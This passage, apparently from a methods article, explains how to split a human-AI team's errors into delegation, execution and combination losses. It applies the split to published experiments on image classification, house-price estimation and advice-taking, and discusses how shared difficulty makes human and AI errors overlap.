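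The groups' raw scores were similar, but the baseline was slightly higher for the people who saw the estimate at once, so they had used what was available less well. The finding that answering first reduces reliance loss is less secure. The paper's main text reports it, but in the appendix, which uses grouped cases, the lower reliance loss belongs to the people who saw the estimate at once. One of the two statements may be an error. Also, only the people who answered first left a record of their own views. It would be unwise to choose an interface based on this comparison until someone repeats it.

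### A wider set of experiments

No later study seems to have applied these formulas to a new experiment, but some report enough data to apply them. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made diagnoses first without an AI and then with one. The study reports relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, so a reader who has the group sizes can calculate both losses.

The most closely related work is *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. These include the hotel reviews, the re-arrest predictions, and datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and news headlines. The paper uses signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice and how readily they follow advice in general.

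On average, people and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. The AI was wrong and the person right in 13% of all cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those.

Those percentages work out to 13.9 points of missed delegations and 2.6 of needless ones, or 11.3 points of reliance loss and 5.2 of discrimination loss. These figures are rough because the percentages are averages over very different tasks, but pooling people can only understate the reliance loss. So in these experiments, following the AI too rarely seems to have been the larger problem, the reverse of the LSAT result.

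Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. The same arithmetic shows where the gain comes from:

| | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
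|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 34% | 20% | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Independent second person | 71% | 53% | 0.8 | 12.2 |

The second person sided with the AI far more often than the advised person did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two were almost equally able to tell correct advice from incorrect. The usual signal-detection measure of this ability, the distance in standard deviations between the rates of siding with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, is about 0.43 for the advised person and 0.48 for the second. The paper's abstract attributes the procedure's advantage to people's poor discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. Better discrimination would have helped the advised people, but on these averages the procedure works mainly by giving the AI's answer more weight.

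### What averages over many studies leave out

The largest body of evidence on human-AI teams measures only their overall performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from the 106 experiments mentioned at the start, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems could be averaged. On average, teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23, or by 0.27 on decision tasks.

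The average combines gains and losses. The team beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would give them a smaller discrimination loss in the terms used here.

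The divide could appear without any such difference in skill. On average in the ten datasets, people adopt correct advice 34% of the time and keep their own correct answers 80% of the time. Suppose they do the same on 100 items, where both parties are right on 56, only the AI on 21, only the person on 13, and neither on ten. The AI alone scores 77 and the team 73.5, which is 3.5 points below the better party. If the 21 and the 13 are swapped, the person alone scores 77. With the same behaviour, the team now scores 77.2, just above the better party, because people who mostly keep their own answers lose little when those answers are the better ones.

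Two of the examples that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss come from a single study that used the same design for both tasks. When people classified birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the team scored 90%. People alone were wrong on 19% of the items, so the AI could have corrected them on at most that share. If each final answer was either the person's or the AI's, people must have adopted the AI's correct answer on at least 9% of the items, while rarely giving up correct answers of their own. For this task, the suggestion that people knew when to trust the AI is convincing.

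With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The usual reading is that they should have followed the AI more. But suppose that the two parties' successes overlap as little as possible, so that in every 100 reviews both are right on 28, only the person on 27 and only the AI on 45. Three very different teams would then score 69:

| | Follows the AI | Missed delegations | Needless delegations | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
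|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows too seldom | 14 of 72 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Follows too often | 68 of 72 | 4 | 27 | 23 | 8 |
| Follows on the wrong reviews | 44 of 72 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 30 |

If the successes overlap completely instead, the team could gain at most four points from better choices, all of them by following the AI more often. The published totals are consistent with all of these teams.

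Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, so the exact figures are provisional, but the pattern matches that of 2024.

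Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, a reader can't tell whether the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, let alone whether people followed the AI too rarely or on the wrong items.

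## When the final answer belongs to neither party alone

The calculations so far assume that the team's final answer is either the person's or the AI's. Someone who sees the AI's answer can also give a third one, which may be better or worse than both.

Suppose a house lists at $700,000. A person estimates $780,000, sees the AI's estimate of $640,000, and settles on $710,000. She is off by $10,000, although the AI was off by $60,000 and her own first estimate by $80,000. Under the earlier rule, the execution loss is $60,000, the smaller of the two original errors. The delegation loss would then have to be minus $50,000, which makes no sense as an error.

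Another house also lists at $700,000. This time she estimates $740,000 and the AI $720,000. She assumes that the AI overlooked the third bathroom, so she adds $60,000 to its figure and ends at $780,000. But the AI had already counted the bathroom. Her final estimate is off by $80,000, while her original estimate was off by $40,000 and the AI's by $20,000.

A simple compromise can't go wrong in this second way, because any weighted average of two estimates lies between them and so is never further from the price than the worse one. It can be closer than both only if the price also lies between them. She can do worse than both only by going outside that range, as she did with the bathroom.

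### A third part of the loss

The split can handle a final answer that draws on both the person and the AI if it includes a term for how the team combines their answers. On each item, let h be the loss from the person's own answer, a the loss from the AI's, and t the loss from the team's final answer.

- **Execution** is still the smaller of h and a.
- **Delegation** is the amount by which t exceeds the smaller of h and a, counted only up to the larger.
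- **Combination** is whatever remains. It is positive if t is above both h and a, and negative if t is below both.

The three parts always add up to t. For the two houses above and one more, in thousands of dollars:

| | Person off by | AI off by | Team off by | Execution | Delegation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First house | 80 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 0 | −50 |
| Second house | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
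| Third house | 10 | 60 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

On the third house, the person was nearly right but moved halfway to the AI's estimate. This adds as much loss as leaving half of such houses to the AI, so it counts as a delegation loss even though her final figure matches neither original estimate.

When answers are simply right or wrong, combining changes the count in only two cases. In a spoiled agreement, both original answers were right but the final one is wrong. In a rescued failure, both were wrong but the final one is right. The identity becomes

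team errors = shared failures + missed delegations + needless delegations + spoiled agreements − rescued failures.

If only one party was right and the person gives a third, wrong answer, the error still counts as a delegation error, because choosing the right party would have prevented it.

### Complementarity potential and effect

In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer, Kühl, Vössing and Satzger start from the loss of whichever party does better overall. They define the complementarity potential as the amount of that loss the team could remove, and the complementarity effect as the amount it does remove. Each has an inherent part, which comes from using the better party's answer on each item, and a collaborative part, which comes from doing better than either party.

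If the AI is the better party overall, the potential is the average of a, and its two parts are

inherent potential = average of max(0, a − h)

collaborative potential = average of min(a, h).

The effect is the average of a − t. Its parts, written compactly, are

inherent effect = average of max(0, a − max(h, t))

collaborative effect = average of [max(0, min(a, h) − t) − max(0, t − a)].

If the person is better overall, a and h change places.

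In the 25-item example, the potential is the AI's 13 errors. Eight of these are inherent, because the person alone would have been right, and the other five, which both got wrong, are collaborative. Suppose the team makes nine errors. It gets three of the eight right by using the person's answer, and three of the five right as well, but it gets two items wrong that the AI would have got right. The inherent effect is 3, the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1, and the total of 4 is 31% of the potential.

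The collaborative potential equals the execution loss, but the collaborative effect differs from the combination part. The formula for the collaborative effect subtracts every item on which the team does worse than the AI, including missed delegations, where the person kept her own wrong answer. In the 25-item example, the two spoiled items are combination errors only if the person would also have been right on them. The collaborative effect can therefore be negative even when blending the answers did no harm.

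### House prices with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues applied these measures to two experiments. In one, people estimated the listing prices of 15 houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's prediction with a range showing its uncertainty, and then gave a final figure. The AI used the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 53 saw only this information, and 48 also saw a photograph of the house. The table gives average errors and their parts in dollars.

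| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Team | 160,095 | 148,009 |
| Inherent potential | 42,995 | 61,970 |
| Inherent effect | 14,468 | 27,860 |
| Collaborative potential | 120,085 | 101,110 |
| Collaborative effect | −11,483 | −12,789 |

The team beat the AI by a statistically significant margin only when people had the photograph. Hemmer and colleagues emphasise that the photograph raised both the inherent potential and the share of it that people realised, which rose from 34% to 45%.

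The same figures look less favourable when we use them to split the team's loss. Subtracting the execution loss from the team's error leaves a loss from delegation and combination of about $40,000 without the photograph and $47,000 with it. The photograph cut the execution loss by about $19,000, but the loss from how people used the two estimates rose by $7,000. It rose even though people achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, because the possible improvement was also larger.

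The published averages don't separate delegation from combination. Some combining clearly helped, because on three of the 15 houses the final estimates were, on average, more accurate than both the people's own estimates and the AI's. Losses on other houses outweighed those gains, and the collaborative effect measures only the net result.

### An AI that knows what people don't

In the other experiment, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog or airplane. They first classified each picture on their own, then saw the AI's answer without any measure of its confidence, and then made a final choice. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier and the other with a "complementary" version, which the researchers had also trained on human answers so that it would do well on pictures people find hard. Each AI got four of the 15 pictures wrong.

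Teams with the ordinary AI were wrong on 24.7% of pictures, and teams with the complementary AI on 14.6%. Both beat the AI alone, at 26.7%, and people alone, at about 30%. The published components give the following split, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | 20.3 | 1.9 |
| Needless delegations | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Missed delegations, net of combining | 1.8 | 9.9 |
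| Team errors | 24.7 | 14.6 |

The complementary AI almost eliminated shared failures, but missed delegations rose more than fivefold. Part of that increase was unavoidable, since there were far more pictures on which only the AI was right. But people also missed a larger share of these, about 36% instead of 18%. When only the person was right, they gave up their answer 11% of the time instead of 42%. People thus kept their own answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Seeing the AI fail on pictures that looked easy may have made them trust it less.

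Rescued failures were rare. They occurred on three pictures, for individual participants, so the combination category would hardly have changed this split.

The improvement would probably be smaller if a team used the complementary AI on every picture. The researchers chose 15 pictures on which the complementary AI and the ordinary one were equally accurate but made different mistakes. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary AI was wrong on 33.75% and the ordinary one on 26.66%.

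Both experiments also measure potential in hindsight, so some of it may be luck. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* similarly criticizes complementarity in this form as only an after-the-fact indicator of relative accuracy.

### What the AI's information is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work with expected losses instead. They compare a person who decides alone with the same person after she has seen the AI's answer, and prove that

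reduction in expected loss = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it.

The value is how much an ideal decision-maker with the person's information would gain by also seeing the AI's answer. The penalty is how far the person's decisions fall short of that ideal. The equation holds for squared error and some related losses, but not for the absolute errors in the house-price experiment or for a plain count of mistakes. It also assumes the person uses their own information perfectly when deciding alone.

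Their main example of misuse is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's answer as independent of her own even though both rest partly on the same evidence. The bathroom example was a case of this. In their model, the person and the AI each average the clues they have, and if she ignores the overlap, she counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose that guessing the average price for every house gives a mean squared error of 100, and that a person using eight clues reduces this to 50. An AI has four equally good clues. The table shows what happens if the person already knows three of the AI's clues, and if she knows only one.

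| | Three of the AI's four clues shared | One of four shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Ideal use of both estimates | 48.9 | 43.7 |
| Person who ignores the overlap | 52 | 44 |
| Value of the AI's information | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Penalty | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but its advice makes her less accurate in one and more accurate in the other. In general, Amin and colleagues find that even a weak AI helps such a person if she knows less than half of what it knows. If she knows more than that, the AI has to be strong enough for its new information to outweigh the double counting. In this example, if she knows at least three quarters of the AI's clues, it cannot make the pair more accurate than both of its members, however strong it is.

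Once the AI is strong enough, it does better without her, even when the overlap is small. If it has 24 clues and she knows six of them, the AI's error is 25 alone and 26 with her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform collaboration unless people learn to use AI better. Their result comes from a model of one particular mistake, and they did not test it on people.

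The penalty corresponds to delegation error but is broader, because it covers badly weighted blends as well as the choice of the wrong party. The value of the AI's information has no counterpart in the two-way split, because it is a possible gain over working alone rather than a kind of error. Execution error corresponds most closely to the loss that remains after ideal use, which is 48.9 or 43.7 in the table.

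Sometimes all of the value comes from combining the two parties' judgments. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a chance of disease above 50%, neither party alone would treat anyone. Together they would treat 49% of the patients who have the disease, and each of those cases is a rescued failure. But if both flags come from the same smudge on the same X-ray, a doctor who treats because of the second flag is counting one piece of evidence twice.

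### When advice beats automation

An error analysis doesn't always need a combination category when the person sees the AI's answer. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* compares automation, in which the AI answers alone, with augmentation, in which a person answers with the AI's advice. Which is better depends on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity exists when people do relatively well on the tasks that are hard for the AI. Within-task complementarity exists when, on a given task, people adopt correct advice more readily than incorrect advice.

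Let H and A be the chances that the person and the AI are right on a task when working alone. Let c be the share of correct advice she adopts when her own answer is wrong, and w the share of wrong advice she adopts when her own answer is right. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, the article's online appendix, prove that automation is more accurate than augmentation when

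[A ÷ (1 − A)] ÷ [H ÷ (1 − H)] > (1 − w) ÷ (1 − c).

Rearranging the terms makes the condition easier to read:

A(1 − H)(1 − c) > (1 − A)H(1 − w).

The left side is the rate of missed delegations, and the right side is the rate at which the person corrects the AI's mistakes. Automation is more accurate than augmentation when she overrules the AI wrongly more often than rightly. For example, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person is right 70% of the time. She adopts 60% of the AI's correct advice when her own answer is wrong, and 30% of its wrong advice when her own answer is right. In 1,000 tasks, she corrects 98 of the AI's mistakes and rejects correct advice she needed 96 times, so augmentation gets two more tasks right than automation. If the AI's accuracy rises to 85% and she behaves as before, she corrects about 74 mistakes and rejects correct advice she needed 102 times,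 so automation is more accurate.

The formula has no term for spoiled agreements or rescued failures. In this model, augmentation is a choice between two answers, and all of its avoidable errors are delegation errors.

Fügener and colleagues tested the model with data from August 2019, when 146 people classified 100 pictures of dog breeds and other subjects on their own and 160 people classified them with the AI's advice. They fitted lines relating people's accuracy to the AI's score for its top-ranked class. As that score rose from zero to one, fitted accuracy rose from 24% to 98% with advice and from 44% to 75% without it. The lines cross at a score of about 0.47, below which people did better without seeing the AI's answer.

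The researchers then simulated the best way to divide the pictures when 100 human answers were available. The AI alone answered the 64 easiest, individuals with advice answered 16, and small groups without advice answered the 20 hardest. This raised accuracy by 19.5 points compared with one unaided person per picture. Giving every picture to the AI would have raised it by 8.9 points, and assigning one advised person to each picture would have raised it by 11.7. Most of the gain therefore came from who answered which pictures, though the extra people on hard pictures also helped.

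Another 152 people saw the AI's certainty along with its advice. They gave less weight to wrong advice, but also slightly less to correct advice, and their accuracy barely changed.

### When to add the third category

If the person can't see the AI's answer, or if the interface makes her choose between that answer and her own, the split into delegation errors and execution errors is exact, so a researcher should leave out the combination category.

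If the answer is a number, the category belongs in the analysis from the start, because a person's final answer can easily be closer to the truth than either original answer, or further from it. If the answer is one of a fixed set of options, the researcher should first count the spoiled agreements and rescued failures. The category is worth adding if there are enough of them to change which type of error is the largest, or if their number exceeds the margin of error on the number of delegation errors. Otherwise, a sentence giving both counts is enough.

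A report should list the gains and losses from combining answers separately. Suppose the person in the 100-item example gave the right final answer on four of the ten items that she and the AI had both got wrong, but the wrong final answer on four items that both had got right. The team would still make 26 errors, and a net combination figure of zero would hide all eight changes.

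## Items that are hard for both parties

A person and an AI are both likely to misidentify a half-hidden dog in a blurred photograph. When both would fail on an item, no choice of party can prevent the error. But one party may get a hard item right by luck. If the delegator chose the other party, the error looks like bad delegation and counts as a delegation error under the hindsight standard. Anyone who splits a team's errors therefore needs to know how much the two parties struggle with the same items.

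### Overlap beyond chance

Some shared failures would occur even if the two parties' errors had nothing to do with each other. As before, let h and a be 1 when the person and the AI are wrong, and 0 when they are right. Then

shared-failure rate = person's error rate × AI's error rate + covariance of h and a.

The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the parties tend to fail on the same items, and negative if each tends to fail where the other succeeds. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For a party with error rate e, the standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)).

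In the poodle experiment, people working alone were wrong on 28.3% of pictures and the AI on 23%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 6.5% of pictures. The reported accuracy ceiling of 89.9% implies that both were wrong on 10.1%.

| | If errors were independent | Implied by the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Only the person right | 16.5% | 12.9% |
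| Only the AI right | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| Neither right | 6.5% | 10.1% |

Each row differs by 3.6 percentage points, which is the covariance. The correlation is about 0.19. Better delegation can help only on pictures that exactly one party gets right, and the overlap in errors reduces that group from 38.3% of pictures to 31.1%.

These figures were calculated from pooled results and are not a published finding. The 28.3% and the ceiling may also come from different groups of people, but if the groups' error rates differed by one percentage point, the correlation would still be between 0.17 and 0.21. The small number of pictures matters more, because the AI got only 23 wrong and another hundred pictures could easily give a different correlation.

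### Difficulty alone can create the overlap

Two parties' errors can be correlated simply because some items are harder than others, even if the parties don't see or reason alike. Suppose half of the items are easy, and each party gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and each party gets 50% of them right. Within each half, the parties' errors are independent.

Each party is wrong on 27.5% of all items, so if their errors were independent across all items, both would fail on 7.6% of them. Both actually fail on 0.25% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 12.6%. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, higher than the 0.19 in the poodle experiment. Differences in difficulty between the pictures may therefore be enough to explain that experiment's correlation.

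The team is wrong on 27.5% of these items on average, however the delegator divides them. Under the hindsight standard, 12.6 percentage points of that are shared failures and the other 14.9 are delegation errors. Under the expected standard, there is no delegation error, because both parties are equally likely to be right on any given item. Of the 14.9 points, 12.5 come from the hard half, so the hindsight standard would make delegation training look most useful on those items, even though it would not reduce errors there.

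The effect reverses when different items are hard for each party. In the earlier example of a team that shared close-ups and distant shots, the person was weaker on distant shots and the AI was weaker on close-ups. Each had an error rate of 25%, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on 6.25% of items. They both failed on only 5.5%, so the covariance was negative.

### Did the AI struggle with the pictures people found hard?

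Participants who learned to delegate pictures they were unsure about gained little accuracy. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to poor metaknowledge, but shared difficulty could also explain it. If the AI was also weak on the pictures people found hard, even a participant with perfect metaknowledge would have gained less by delegating them.

The published charts can't settle this, because they rank the pictures by human accuracy alone, and the researchers don't report how the AI did on each picture.

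In the pooled figures, the AI was less accurate on pictures people got wrong (about 64%) than on pictures they got right (82%). A person who delegated exactly the pictures she would have mislabelled would therefore have reached 89.9% accuracy. If the AI had been as accurate on those pictures as on the whole set (77%), she would have reached 93.5%. The difference of 3.6 points is the covariance given earlier.

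That weakness can't explain why people who delegated scored 12 to 16 points below 89.9%, because the 89.9% already allows for it. It may explain much of why delegating more helped so little. Under the enforced rule, participants kept the 66.5% of pictures they rated 4 (certain), and the AI took the other 33.5%. The team was right on 77.5%. The AI's accuracy on its share depends on how well people did on theirs:

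| People's accuracy on the pictures they kept | Implied AI accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 87% | 59% |
| 82% | 69% |
| 78% | 77% |

The first row assumes that the enforced group did as well on the pictures it rated 4 as the free-choice group did. It probably did worse, because its members seem to have overstated their certainty. The middle row is a guess at the size of that effect. If that guess is right, the AI's weakness on doubtful pictures lost the team nearly three points, about as many as the enforced rule gained. The same rule would have gained roughly twice as many with an AI that was equally good on every picture.

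Poor metaknowledge still seems to be part of the explanation. Participants' certainty ratings, which concerned their own answers and not the AI's ability, barely varied across the difficult pictures.

The flat delegation rate on those same pictures is weaker evidence, because a person's best choice depends on the gap between her chance of being right and the AI's. If both chances fall by the same amount on a harder picture, she has no reason to delegate it more often. People who seem to delegate at random may then lose little accuracy.

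Separating the two explanations would require the AI's answer to each of the 100 pictures, which anyone with the pictures could get by running Inception v3 again. These answers would show the AI's accuracy at each level of human certainty. The free-choice group was right on 52% of the kept pictures that it rated 2 for certainty. If the AI was right on 77% of those, delegating them would have gained 25 correct answers per hundred, and better metaknowledge would have helped. If the AI's accuracy was only 55%, the gain would have been three per hundred. Extending the test to delegated pictures would also require the answers that people would have given to them.

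### Overlap in larger image studies

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a standard measure of such overlap, called error consistency. It starts with the share of items on which two parties are either both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

If the two parties' errors were independent, the expected share of items that both get right or both get wrong would be the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. In the poodle experiment, the expected share was 61.7% and the actual share was 68.9%. That gives an error consistency of 0.19, the same as the correlation. The two measures are nearly equal whenever the parties have similar accuracy.

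Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks on several kinds of altered pictures. On pictures where each object had the texture of something else, ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an error consistency of 0.068 with people, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. Two networks with different designs reached 0.793 with each other on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks use very different strategies.

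A low score is better evidence that two parties use different strategies than a high score is that they use the same one. The easy and hard items above give an error consistency of 0.25, even though the parties have nothing in common except which items they find hard. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for showing that two parties use the same strategy.

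Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how overlap limits a team that combines its members' answers. They added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs and collected almost 29,000 labels from 145 people, each rated as low, medium or high confidence. Five neural networks, each with several degrees of extra training, labelled the same photographs.

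In their statistical model, a person or network gives every possible label a hidden score, and the correct label usually gets a higher one. The correlation between two parties measures how much their scores tend to be too high or too low on the same labels for the same pictures. It was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. These correlations are between scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.19 for errors.

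Their formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each party alone is right 70% of the time. If a program combines their scores in the best possible way, the pair's accuracy is:

| Correlation between scores | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% |
| 0.4 | 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 71.5% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

A person would therefore gain more from an AI partner than from an equally accurate second person. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for cases where a person paired with a network outperforms both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This happened only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the network fell within a fairly narrow range. Lower correlation between them widens that range, but the model predicts a limit even at zero correlation.

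Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used the same pictures to show that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence more reliably separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

When two parties differ greatly in accuracy, Steyvers and colleagues find that a higher correlation between them can improve the combined answer. A program can use the weaker party's scores to correct errors that also affect the stronger party's scores. This benefit does not extend to delegation, because a delegator can only pick one answer or the other. At given error rates, more overlap between the parties' errors always lowers the highest accuracy that delegation can reach.

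### Hard for people and hard for machines

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined difficulty directly. They used small pictures in ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship, and three crowd workers labelled each picture. The workers' labels were right on about 82% of the pictures. Thirteen image classifiers trained on similar labels were right on 84% to 90%.

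The researchers first ranked the pictures by difficulty for machines, using either a classifier's confidence or the number of other classifiers that were right. Human accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points for each point of machine confidence or agreement, while machine accuracy rose by a full point. When machines were least confident, people were more accurate than the machines.

The researchers then ranked the pictures by how long people took to label them and how much people disagreed. This time, both people and machines did worse on the harder pictures.

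Both results can hold at once. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, five are hard for both people and machines, 15 are hard only for machines, and 80 are easy for both. Machines struggle with all five pictures that people find hard, but people struggle with only five of the 20 that machines find hard. A study that ranks pictures by human difficulty alone would miss the 15 pictures on which handing the task to a person helps most.

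Liu and colleagues also report how often at least one member of a pair was right, which makes it possible to calculate the overlap. For a classifier trained by a standard method, with 85% accuracy, the figures are:

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Shared failures if independent | Actual shared failures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 0.11 |
| Majority of three people | 91.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.15 |
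| Another classifier | 90.0% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.57 |

The person was less accurate than the other classifier but a more useful potential partner for this one. The other classifier was the best machine partner Liu and colleagues found for it, so the rest would have added even less.

The low correlation with a single person may partly reflect careless labelling. When a worker clicks "truck" for an obvious ship, the mistake has nothing to do with the picture, so the AI is unlikely to make the same one. A majority vote removes many such slips, which may be why its correlation is slightly higher. People who paid closer attention might make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the AI.

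### Do stronger models share more errors?

Recent evidence suggests that AI models often make the same errors as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of answers, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

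In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each answer. They criticise error consistency for treating two different wrong answers as agreement. For delegation, however, this treatment is right, because both parties fail the item either way.

It is less clear whether stronger models also fail more like people. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks and found that the more accurate ones' errors overlapped more with people's errors on silhouettes but less on ordinary photographs. They found no trend on line drawings or on pictures with swapped textures.

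Newer models still make many mistakes that people don't. *LAION-C* (2025) tested modern vision models on pictures unlike those in their training data and found error consistencies with people between 0.15 and 0.45. These are higher than ResNet-50's 0.068, but the difference may come from the pictures, which were not the same, rather than the models. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared which questions people and models got wrong on six chart-reading tests. On every test, the models' pattern of errors resembled people's much less than the patterns of two random halves of the participants resembled each other.

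Two studies provide only indirect evidence about items that are hard for both parties. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models that handle both pictures and text make fewer errors of every type when describing scenes. The type that remains noticeable suggests that they sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models listed what they saw in pictures, and a second check flagged doubtful items. At the same rate of accepted items, a different model caught nine of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while GPT-6.1 itself caught six. The difference could easily be chance, and even the better check missed 14 errors.

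No published study seems to have measured how often the strongest models of 2026 fail on the same items as people. So a team that replaces its human member with a second AI can't assume that the second AI will catch as many of the first one's mistakes as the person did, even if it is more accurate than the person.

### Reporting the split by difficulty

A researcher can check how far shared difficulty affects a split in four steps:

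1. Report the shared-failure rate next to the product of the two error rates. Resample both people and items to show how uncertain the difference is.
2. Rate each item's difficulty for people and for the AI separately. Other people's accuracy can supply the human rating, and repeated runs or confidence scores can supply the AI's.
3. Sort the items into four groups: easy for both, hard only for the person, hard only for the AI, and hard for both. Report the split for each group.
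4. Within each group, compare the shared failures with the product of the two error rates again.

Difficulty ratings should not come from the same answers used to split the errors. Otherwise, every mistake makes the item look harder for the party that made it, even if the mistake was a careless slip on an easy picture. Liu and colleagues avoided this in one of their rankings by rating difficulty with 12 classifiers and testing the thirteenth.

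In this hypothetical example, a person keeps all 100 items. She and the AI each have an error rate of 5% on items that are easy for both and 60% on items that are hard for both. On the other items, the error rate is 50% for the party that finds them hard and 10% for the other. Errors are independent within each group.

| | Items | Person's errors | AI's errors | Shared failures | Delegation errors, hindsight | Delegation errors, expected |
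|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Hard only for the person | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 6 |
| Hard only for the AI | 15 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hard for both | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 18 | 5.25 | 12.75 | 6 |

Both parties have an overall error rate of 18%, so they would share 3.24 failures if their errors were independent. They actually share 5.25, mostly on the ten items that are hard for both. The hindsight standard counts 12.75 delegation errors, but the person could avoid only six of them in expectation, by handing over the 15 items that are hard only for her. The positive covariance for the whole set does not show that she could do this.

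With real data, the rate of shared failures may exceed the product of the two parties' error rates even within a group. The groups may be too broad, so that some items in the "hard" group are much harder than others. The two parties may also share a more specific weakness; for example, the same picture may mislead both in the same way. Or the answer key may be wrong, in which case the researcher records a shared failure when both parties were right. The quickest way to find the cause is to look at the items, starting with those on which the person and the AI confidently gave the same "wrong" answer.

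Using an AI to produce the answer key is risky. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In a delegation study, this could reverse the labels. If a person labels a picture herself instead of delegating it and correctly calls it a poodle, but the team's AI and the judge both call it a husky, the researcher will record her correct answer as a missed delegation.

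## Choosing a repair for each type of error

Delegation errors and execution errors need different repairs, because a rule about when to delegate does not improve anyone's ability to recognise a poodle in a picture, and a better image model does not help with pictures it never receives.

| What the split shows | Likely fault | Repairs to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Many missed delegations, few needless ones | The person hands over too few items | A rule or default that favours the AI, incentives, a correction for overconfidence |
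| Many needless delegations, few missed ones | The person hands over too many items | A rule that favours the person, incentives, checks on the AI's answers |
| Many of both | The person hands over the wrong items | Better information about what each party does well, or a different delegator |
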